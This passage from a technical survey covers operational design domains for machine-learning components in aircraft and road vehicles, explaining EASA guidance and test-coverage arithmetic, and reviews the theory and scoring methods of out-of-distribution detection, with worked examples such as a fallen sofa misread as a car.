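Aviation engineers have begun to give the learned component an ODD of its own. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach, which came out of an industry effort to write a certification standard. Engineers start from the conditions specified for the whole aircraft, which aviation documents call the "operational domain". (For road vehicles, that term means the conditions actually met.) They then allocate part of the specified conditions to each layer below: the subsystem, the machine-learning constituent, and the model inside the constituent. A constituent is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

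The parameters fall into three groups. Environmental parameters include air temperature and wind, as well as the brightness, contrast and blur of an image. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters cover whether the component must cope with worn or failed parts, so they can include a muddy lens, which ISO 34503 addresses only in an annex.

Each parameter has a range of allowed values and, where relevant, a distribution, which describes how often each value occurs. The distribution matters because a dataset can span the range and still be poor training data. For example, if an ODD runs from −40°C to 50°C, a dataset could have one recording at each extreme and all the rest at 20°C. A model trained on it would learn very little about cold conditions.

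Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the method with a component used during take-off and described by altitude and Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component must still handle an airport below sea level, so it has to keep those inputs away from the model and use another function for them.

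Operating the system can then show that the specification itself was wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, or they missed a requirement and the limit should have been nearer Mach 0.5.

The authors sort the data by their position relative to an ODD. For the model in this example, the categories look like this:

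| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Both parameters at their limits, in a situation that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Both at their limits, in a situation that can't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
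| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same outlier, recorded at 2,000 ft after a scaling mistake |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Outliers are the easiest problem data to handle, because a monitor can compare the altitude with the limit. Inliers are harder because a mistaken altitude of 2,000 feet looks ordinary, and a monitor would need a second, independent source of altitude to detect the mistake.

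Novelty, which has a narrower meaning here than in "novelty detection", is harder still. The warm-air example arises because the engineers left air temperature out of the ODD, although temperature changes the Mach number that corresponds to a given airspeed. The model then gives an aircraft at Mach 0.3 the response suited to Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may be unable to detect such data. If engineers had known how to detect them, they would have made the missing feature a parameter. Checking the model's output can catch cases where the response falls outside a plausible range. Otherwise, the remedy is to identify the parameters more thoroughly before training.

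By this definition, the sofa on a clear motorway is novelty data if nobody listed debris in the ODD. But the pessimism applies more to the take-off component than to a camera. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number has no input that could distinguish warm air from cold. A camera records the sofa in thousands of pixels even if the ODD doesn't list debris, so a detector that works on the image instead of the list of parameters has information it could use.

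### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same categories of data in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). It expects an applicant to define the parameters of the constituent's ODD, trace each one to the corresponding system-level condition, if there is one, and write requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Experts in both the surrounding system and the learned component should then review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

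Some parameters have no counterpart at the aircraft level. EASA's examples include blur caused by vibration at the camera. The constituent's range for a parameter can be narrower than the system's if the model performs well enough in only part of the system's range. In exceptional cases it can be wider, because data from outside the system's range may improve the model's performance.

The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending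 it to more techniques and to systems that may operate with no person present.

Applicants must still work out largely for themselves how to get from system-level assumptions to an ODD for the learned component, which is the hardest step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on it. Heyn's interviewees in the car industry described much the same difficulty four years earlier.

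### Tracing data to the ODD and back

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a method for linking an ODD explicitly to a dataset. The ODD becomes a set of scenarios, each made up of the vehicle, the other road users and an environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical rules remove scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. A function then maps each remaining scenario to the recordings in the dataset that show it.

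This mapping lets an engineer check three properties of a dataset. Completeness means that every scenario has data, and sufficient support means that every scenario has at least a minimum number of recordings. The support distribution, which is how the recordings are spread across scenarios, shows whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. The engineer starts with a plain-language ODD, breaks it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and writes the formal scenarios. The engineer then examines the dataset along the same dimensions and adds missing recordings or prunes unneeded ones.

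Tracing from scenarios to recordings can reveal missing data, and tracing from recordings to scenarios can reveal gaps in the ODD. For example, if the ODD includes motorways at dusk in light rain, and the mapping returns no recordings of a motorcycle in those conditions, the team knows what to record. If some recordings show a horse-drawn carriage and match no scenario, the team could prune them as irrelevant. But if they came from roads that the vehicle will use, the ODD may be incomplete, and pruning would destroy the only evidence of the omission.

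Rabe expects that pruning will shrink datasets substantially while preserving performance. However, the work is a doctoral proposal, and the experiments to test this on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes are still planned. The mapping also works only for recorded features, so no formalism can identify wet roads if no field in the dataset records whether the road was wet.

### Counting what the tests cover

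*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) quotes EASA's anticipated requirement as "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". This coverage would have to be sufficiently complete and representative. One method EASA suggests for completeness is to divide each parameter into ranges, which splits the ODD into a grid of multidimensional boxes, and count the data points in each box.

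The number of boxes grows fast. Take a modest ODD with ten attributes and four values for each, for example dry, light rain, moderate rain and heavy rain:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations

One example per box would also be too few to show that the classifier is reliable there. To be 95% confident that its error rate in a box is below 1%, a tester needs to see it classify about 300 independent examples from that box without error. Testing every box this way would take roughly 315 million labelled examples in total.

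Testers therefore often settle for covering every *pair* of values. Ten attributes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values:

45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values

A single scene has one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 of the 720 pairs of values. Covering all the pairs takes at least 16 scenes, and about 30 well-chosen ones are enough. That is far fewer than covering every full combination would take, and covering only pairs is reasonable if most failures depend on just one or two conditions.

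Thirty scenes leave 1,048,546 of the full combinations and most three-way combinations untested. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes and 64 ways to assign them values, which makes 7,680 triples, and 30 scenes can contain at most 3,600 of them. Suppose a classifier fails when low sun reflects off a wet road in front of a white lorry. The tests might include low sun on a wet road with a red car, a white lorry on a wet road at noon, and a white lorry in low sun on a dry road. These scenes cover every pair of the three conditions, and the classifier can pass them all but still fail when the three occur together. The tester can cover every triple, which takes at least 64 scenes, but may still miss failures that need four conditions.

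*From High-Dimensional Spaces* describes making the grid smaller by grouping parameters, removing combinations that can't occur and dividing continuous ranges into steps. Each simplification relies on somebody's knowledge of the road. Merging time of day and light level into one attribute with four values would cut the grid to 4⁹, or 262,144 boxes, but would leave no box for an unlit tunnel at noon. Similarly, a rule that excludes snow in warm weather would omit snow falling from a lorry's roof on a warm, sunny morning.

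*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness, which is whether the data span the combinations of conditions, from representativeness, which is whether the data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. Most existing work deals with completeness, including a combinatorial testing framework called CACTus, whose author didn't quantify how representatively the tests fill the space. The two aims can conflict. Thirty scenes chosen to cover pairs of conditions may give heavy snow the same weight as dry weather, while a million images that follow real frequencies would include, on average, only one of a combination that occurs once in a million. A developer needs both kinds of data and has to report the results separately, since a good average over representative driving can hide total failure in a rare combination.

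A dataset can also lack things that no attribute describes. Images could fill all 1,048,576 boxes without any of them showing a sofa. EASA acknowledges that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", and points to statistical methods that compare whole collections of images without naming what is in them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) looks for richer descriptions instead, because tree-shaped taxonomies like ISO's are too simple to capture the logical relationships among the things in a scene. A taxonomy can list "pedestrian" and "parked van", but the dangerous case may be a child stepping out from behind the van. A richer language would let testers specify that case, but only if they thought of it.

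### Whose description should engineers trust?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid of the University of York say they think the industry is putting its effort in the wrong place. They accept that a written domain works well for conventional machinery. Engineers can build a pump for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers did, but a neural network does not. In one of their examples, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, a mistake that nobody could have predicted from a description of weather and road types, however detailed.

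They conclude that relying too much on human-centred descriptions will produce false confidence. Tightening the ODD, testing more edge cases and adding training data will at best "plug a few more holes", at a cost that may exceed the benefit. They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it works, then design protections for the gaps. Engineers would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to mitigate it. The monitor would detect conditions in which the model performs poorly, which may not be the fog and rain that trouble human drivers.

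The coverage arithmetic supports the warning. A team could report that it had covered 100% of pairs, and a reader could easily take that to mean 100% of the ODD. The proposed solution is much less certain, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is. The results of the interrogation would have to be translated from the model's internal numbers into something a safety engineer can use. Each retraining could also move the gaps, so part of the safety analysis would have to be redone.

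The reply to them is that people can review and enforce only what they can describe. EASA's expert reviewers can argue about whether a range of visibility is right, but nobody can argue about the shape of a region in a space with millions of pixel values. A regulator can forbid night driving, and a fleet operator can keep its cars in the depot when snow is forecast. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities begin by asking an applicant what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and what the system should not be used for. An answer in terms of network features would not be useful to the authorities.

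That is a good reason to keep the written ODD, but it doesn't make the ODD a more accurate account of what the model learned. Ryan and McDermid would also keep it, using the human description to design the model before examining what it learned. The disagreement is mostly about how much assurance the description provides, and there Ryan and McDermid have the better case. A review can establish that "heavy rain" is sensibly defined and included in the dataset, but not that the model recognises a cyclist in those conditions.

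*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a method in which people choose the parameters and the recorded data determine the boundary. The method encloses the sampled points in a region and treats anything outside as beyond the ODD. A vehicle could then detect a combination of rain and darkness that its data never contained, even if each was within its own limit. The method deliberately leaves out neural OOD detectors, on the grounds that a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD. Because the method checks only the parameters people chose, it would still miss an unexpected object such as a sofa.

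Probing a model could sometimes improve the written ODD. If testers find that large pictures of vehicles on walls fool the classifier, they can name that weakness, add it to the taxonomy, collect examples and have a reviewer check the result. If nobody can describe the weakness, developers must rely on a detector that scores the sensor input directly, and reviewers can judge that detector only by testing it.

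## What theory says about recognising the unknown

Mathematical analysis rules out some detectors of unknown classes without testing. Others can work, but only if an assumption about the world holds, and the training data can't confirm it because they contain no objects from those classes.

### Chow's rule for doubtful inputs

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to label an input. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) restates the rule as rejecting an input when the expected loss from the best available label exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss from the best label is 1 minus the highest class probability.

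Suppose the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, perhaps because the car slows down for a second look. The classifier might score a person wheeling a bicycle over a crossing as 52% cyclist, 47% pedestrian and 1% car. The best label has a 48% chance of being wrong, which is more than 0.2, so the classifier should reject. For the sofa that scored 99% as a car, the label has a 1% chance of being wrong according to its score, so the classifier should accept it.

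Chow's rule is optimal whenever the probabilities are correct, but the sofa's probabilities leave out the possibility that it belongs to none of the three known classes. The rule therefore rejects inputs when the classifier is unsure which known class fits, but misses objects that belong to none of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, note that later theory has mainly studied how rejection changes the error rate on familiar inputs.

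### Open space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues treated the problem as one of geometry in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They call the region far from a class's training examples "open space". Let f(x) be 1 wherever a classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and S a ball large enough to hold both O and the training examples. The open space risk is then

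R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

For the class "car", this is the share of everything the classifier would call a car that lies far from any car in the training data. A classifier could keep the share low by accepting almost nothing, so the quantity to minimise also includes R_ε(f), the error on the training data, with a weight λ that the designer chooses:

R_O(f) + λ R_ε(f)

A simple example is a classifier that receives only an object's length. The training cars are 3.5 to 5 metres long, the training cyclists are 1.5 to 2 metres, and a linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 2.75 metres. It labels everything longer as a car, including a 12-metre bus and a 400-metre goods train. If open space is anything more than half a metre from the range of the training cars, and S runs from 0 to 100 metres, the label "car" covers 97.25 metres of S. Of these, 94.75 metres are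 open space, so the risk is 97%. If S runs to a kilometre instead, the risk is 99.7%. It keeps approaching 100% as S grows, because a single linear boundary divides the space into two halves that both extend without limit.

A second boundary at 6 metres would cut the risk to 23%. Scheirer and colleagues added such a boundary, parallel to the first. But with two or more features, the strip between parallel boundaries is still infinitely long. Later methods such as OpenMax adjust the output of a deep network to reduce the same risk.

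The definition requires the designer to choose how far is "far" and which features to measure distance in. It also weights regions by their size, although some large regions may never contain a real object. If length is the only feature, a 4-metre garden shed that has fallen off a lorry lies among the cars rather than in open space, and no boundary on length could exclude it without also excluding cars.

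### Why some networks are most confident far from their data

Many deep networks are piecewise linear. Their basic operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, the outermost of which extend to infinity. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.

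In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU network's softmax probability for one class approaches 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slope in any region where the network is linear. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

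The length classifier can be rewritten as a tiny ReLU network:

car score = 2 × max(0, length − 2.75)

cyclist score = 2 × max(0, 2.75 − length)

| Object | Length | Car score | Cyclist score | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1.75 m | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Car | 4.25 m | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Bus | 12 m | 18.5 | 0 | 99.999999% |

The bus gets a higher probability of being a car than the car does. Any confidence threshold that rejected the bus would also reject the car, so Chow's rule can't help. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, as some detectors do, doesn't help either, because the probability climbs more slowly but still approaches 100%.

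Other kinds of network behave differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example adds to the scores by an amount that fades with distance from it. Far from every example, all the scores are near zero and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. All the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

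r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how fast an example's influence fades, and α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.05, both class probabilities lie between 45% and 55% at distances above about 2.2.

The ReLU theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. A photograph of a sofa has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a car, so the theorem doesn't explain why the sofa scores 99%. It is more relevant to measurements that can fall far outside their usual range, such as an air temperature recorded in the wrong unit. Hein and colleagues found that the same technique can in principle produce confident but meaningless predictions for images too. Their remedy was to train the network to give every class equal probability on images of noise, and on the small changes to each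 image that most raised its confidence. This also lowered the network's confidence on real images from unrelated datasets.

### The likelihood paradox

A detector could model the inputs instead of using the class scores. A generative model learns the distribution P(X) and can give any new input a density, usually called its likelihood. Unfamiliar inputs should have low likelihoods.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Its analysis of one version of Glow, a model that turns images into random noise by reversible steps, showed that the effect would persist whatever parameter values training produced.

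Even a perfect model of the familiar data can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar data cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the correct model of the familiar data, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for familiar inputs and −0.92 for unfamiliar ones, because the unfamiliar inputs lie where the density is highest. House numbers may be similarly placed among the photographs, since they are plainer images. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models had captured low-level pixel statistics and little of what the images depict.

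A region of high density can also contain almost no samples. With 1,000 independent standard normal values, the density is greatest where all of them are zero. It is about e⁵⁰⁰ times greater there than at a typical sample, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away. Some researchers therefore check whether an input's likelihood is *typical* of the training data, and treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious as well as unusually low ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept the distinction between high density and typicality, but object that typicality has several definitions, which lead to different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

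They also point out that density depends on how a measurement is expressed. If lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 10 metres, every length in that range has the same density. If an engineer records the logarithms of the same lengths instead, a 10-metre object has ten times the density of a 1-metre object.

Other researchers blame the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) traced the problem to the built-in tendencies of the layers in flow models such as Glow. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argued that very small errors in the estimated density can cause failures, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Both explanations imply that a better model should help, but later evidence for this is poor. Li, Lu and colleagues, who include Kirichenko and Wilson, fitted a density model to the features of an image classifier and found that detection of unfamiliar images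 improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

Their own explanation is that a likelihood is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. They illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly but raises the AUROC to 92%, because every larger value then counts as less familiar.

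That gain depends on knowing which side the unfamiliar data are on. If they were centred on −2, the shifted model's AUROC would fall to 8%, while the correct model's would still be 86%. The example shows how much a detector can gain from knowing what the unfamiliar data look like, and how badly it can do if the guess is wrong. It doesn't show that a bad density model makes a better detector in general.

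### When detection can be learned

In an Outstanding Paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, Fang and colleagues used the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to ask whether any amount of training data is enough to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. In their setup, a learner sees n examples of familiar classes and picks a classifier from a fixed family, such as all networks of a certain shape. In use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner isn't told α. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best classifier in the family as n grows. The same algorithm must do this for every α and for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated collection.

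For any chosen classifier, the expected error is

(1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on unfamiliar inputs

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The training data carry no information about α, so the learner has to settle on one line. It can match the best possible error at every α only if the best possible error is also a straight line. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition and prove that detection can't be learned without it.

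The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, such as vans and life-size pictures of vans. If α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting all the lookalikes gives an error rate of 0.1α, and rejecting them gives 0.1(1 − α). It is best to accept them when α is below a half and reject them when it is above, so the lowest possible error rises to 0.05 and then falls again instead of following a straight line. The collection of all possible pairs of distributions includes some that overlap, so detection is not learnable in general, for any family that offers more than one way to divide inputs into accepted and rejected.

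Even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, detection can't be learned if the family of classifiers has limited complexity, each possible input is rejected by at least one classifier in the family, and there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier can accept. Ordinary neural networks normally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues proved that, without overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

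Digital images are finite in number, but a one-megapixel colour image can take 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than seven million digits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, extends the theorems to AUROC and shows that, with a family of complexity d, detection isn't learnable once there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. That threshold grows only slightly faster than d, so a network's complexity would also have to be a number with millions of digits for the limit not to apply.

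The positive results apply only to more restricted collections of distributions. If the collection contains finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and against every unfamiliar distribution in the collection at once. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable family of classifiers, when a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones may overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues do not settle when detection is feasible in that case. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

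Their definition is strict, because it demands a rate of improvement that holds for every distribution in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the learner go on collecting examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say beforehand how many that will be. The results change in several cases:

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable with no preset limit on examples? | Learnable with a limit set in advance? |
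|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
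| As above, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

The "No" in the top row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Several of the other results use a learner that accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution allowed by the assumption could have produced it. Suppose the training cars are 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 metres long, and unknown objects always differ from every possible car by more than 0.3 metres. The learner can accept anything from 3.5 to 4.9 metres. It never accepts an unknown object, but it wrongly rejects a 5-metre car until it has seen an example within 0.3 metres of that length.

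All of that safety comes from the 0.3 metres. The fallen shed violates the assumption, and the training data couldn't have warned anyone.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Most detectors used in practice assume that a trained classifier will respond differently to unknown objects. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, and others measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues consider this approach fundamentally flawed. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so a dog's features may lie among those of trucks.

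In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The features of the dogs almost completely overlapped with those of the cats, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unknown ones. Many photographs in the ImageNet collection show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Detectors based on uncertainty distinguished these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Chow's rule would make the same mistake, since it also responds to uncertainty between known labels.

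Li, Lu and colleagues then go through the usual fixes, starting with an extra class for "other" objects. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but it was not accurate for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another fix is to measure how uncertain the network's own parameters are, for instance by training several networks and comparing their answers. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited familiar data, leaving the detector with no signal even though unknown objects would be as common as ever. In an experiment on a model with a single adjustable layer, detection did get worse as the training set grew. The argument holds for models like this one, whose parameters the familiar data can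 determine completely, but not for every model. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training examples, can stay uncertain where it has no examples, however many it has elsewhere.

They also slightly overstate their case against features. To find the best that any detector could do with a network's features, they trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real developer couldn't do. They call the remaining error of this "oracle" irreducible, but the oracle was linear, and a curved boundary might separate some of the images that a flat one can't. For the largest network they tested, the oracle's error on a difficult set of new classes was only a little over 5%, so the features contained most of the information needed. The real detectors did worse than the oracle largely because they had no way to identify which features mattered, and the features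 that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

The best reply comes from the learnability results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If unknown objects do usually land far from known ones in a network's features, distance is a useful proxy even if it doesn't directly measure whether an object is unknown. Li, Lu and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend training on many classes beforehand, which gives a network more features that can distinguish a new object.

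Their own proposal, to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, has the same difficulty. It requires p(x | unfamiliar), which can't be estimated from familiar examples alone. Every detector therefore has to assume something about the unknown, even one designed to estimate this probability directly. The "wrong questions" argument is a convincing warning against reading a detector's score as the probability that an object is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that such scores are useless. How well they work depends on where unknown objects fall in the feature space, which has to be determined by experiment.

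### How many unknowns to expect

Erlygin and colleagues make room for unknowns in the probabilities by stating two assumptions openly. One is β, the share of inputs expected to be unknown. The other is a density for unknown inputs, which they take to be uniform, at a level u. With K equally common known classes, the probability that input x is unknown becomes

P₀(x) = βu / [ (1 − β)/K × Σ p(x | class) + βu ]

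Take three known classes and a boxy object whose density under "car" is 30 times u and under the other two classes is practically zero. The formula reduces to β / (10(1 − β) + β). Suppose also that accepting an unknown object costs 1,000, because the car may hit it, and rejecting a known one costs 1, for needless braking:

| Expected share of unknowns (β) | Probability that this object is unknown | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Cheaper choice |
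|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.05 | 1.00 | Accept |
| 5% | 0.52% | 5.2 | 0.99 | Reject |
| 50% | 9.1% | 91 | 0.91 | Reject |

The sensor reading is the same in all three rows, but the decision changes when β is about 1%, and the classifier's training data can't be used to tell whether β on the road is above or below that. The vehicle in the earlier example that met 5 unfamiliar objects among 10,005 belongs in the top row. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, if some classifier could separate known from unknown inputs perfectly, knowing the share of unknowns doesn't affect whether detection is learnable. If the two kinds of input overlap, detection can be learnable when that share is known and unlearnable when it isn't.

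Erlygin and colleagues use the probabilities to estimate how likely each of an existing system's decisions is to be wrong, without changing the decisions. The possible errors are accepting an unknown input, assigning a known input to the wrong known class, and rejecting a known input. If all errors are equally serious, adding the probabilities of those that could apply to a decision gives the expected loss in Chow's rule, extended to include unknowns.

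A badly blurred photograph of a known person can land so far from every known face that P₀ is close to 100%, which makes the mistaken rejection look completely safe. The method therefore adds a penalty when an input is probably unknown but doesn't point to any particular unknown person. A muddy camera lens on a car could cause the same confusion, but the tests covered only faces, whales, voices and text, with no driving scenes. The penalty improved the results only slightly on most of those datasets.

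All the tests set β at 50%, so they provide little evidence about roads where unknowns are rare, but they do show what can go wrong when one type of error is rare. The method weights the different errors, and Erlygin and colleagues tuned the weights on held-out data to get the best overall ranking. On one set of questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were known topics that the system had wrongly rejected, so the tuning favoured detecting those. The resulting score was far worse than chance at detecting unknown topics that the system had wrongly accepted, with an AUROC of 20%. A developer who tuned the weights on ordinary driving logs could end up with the same problem, because accepted unknowns would be rare there too. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to reflect how much harm each type of error does instead. For driving, that would mean deciding how many needless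 stops are worth one avoided collision.

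## How detectors score an unfamiliar input

Erlygin and colleagues stated their assumptions about unknown inputs explicitly, but in most working detectors such assumptions are implicit in the formula that scores each input.

Developers usually want a *post-hoc* detector, which they can add to an already trained classifier. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that changing the training is seldom feasible, because the best results often come from networks pretrained on very large datasets, some of which are not public. A post-hoc detector can use the class scores, the features computed just before them, or both. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 methods, half using scores or probabilities and half using features. The best methods depended on the type of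 network and on how different the unknown images were from the known ones.

### Reading the class scores

The simplest method accepts an input if the classifier's top softmax probability exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), thresholding the classifier's confidence is still the most popular method in open-set recognition.

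Suppose that the fallen sofa scores 6, 1 and 0 for car, cyclist and pedestrian, as before, and that an ordinary car scores 12, 7 and 6. The third input is the person wheeling a bicycle over a crossing:

| Input | Scores (car, cyclist, pedestrian) | Top probability | Top score | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 12, 7, 6 | 99% | 12 | 12.0 |
| Person wheeling a bicycle | 7, 11, 10.9 | 52% | 11 | 11.7 |
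| Sofa | 6, 1, 0 | 99% | 6 | 6.0 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the car and the sofa get identical probabilities, and both rank above the person with the bicycle.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, an early improvement. ODIN divides the scores by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters the image to raise the top probability. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success mainly to the division, which brings the softmax closer to the raw scores, and traces later methods back to this idea. But the division can't recover the overall level of the scores, so the car and the sofa still get identical probabilities.

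The maximum logit method skips the softmax and uses the highest class score, or logit, directly. The car scores 12 and the sofa scores 6, so any threshold between those values separates them.

The energy score uses all the class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it for scores f₁ to f_K as

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

The quantity after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp in the table. The car's energy is about −12 and the sofa's about −6, and a detector treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliarity. The link to the softmax shows what the older method loses:

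log(top probability) = top score + E(x)

For the car this is 12 − 12.009, and for the sofa 6 − 6.009, so both come to −0.009. The top score cancels out almost all of the energy, including the part that differed between the two objects. Liu and colleagues found a real pair like this using a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave a top probability of 1.0 to one such photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, although the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11.

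Energy and the top score usually agree closely, because the largest term dominates the sum. The log-sum-exp can exceed the top score by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes but 6.9 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, an input that scored 5.1 for every class would have a log-sum-exp of 12.0, the same as the car, although it matches no class better than another.

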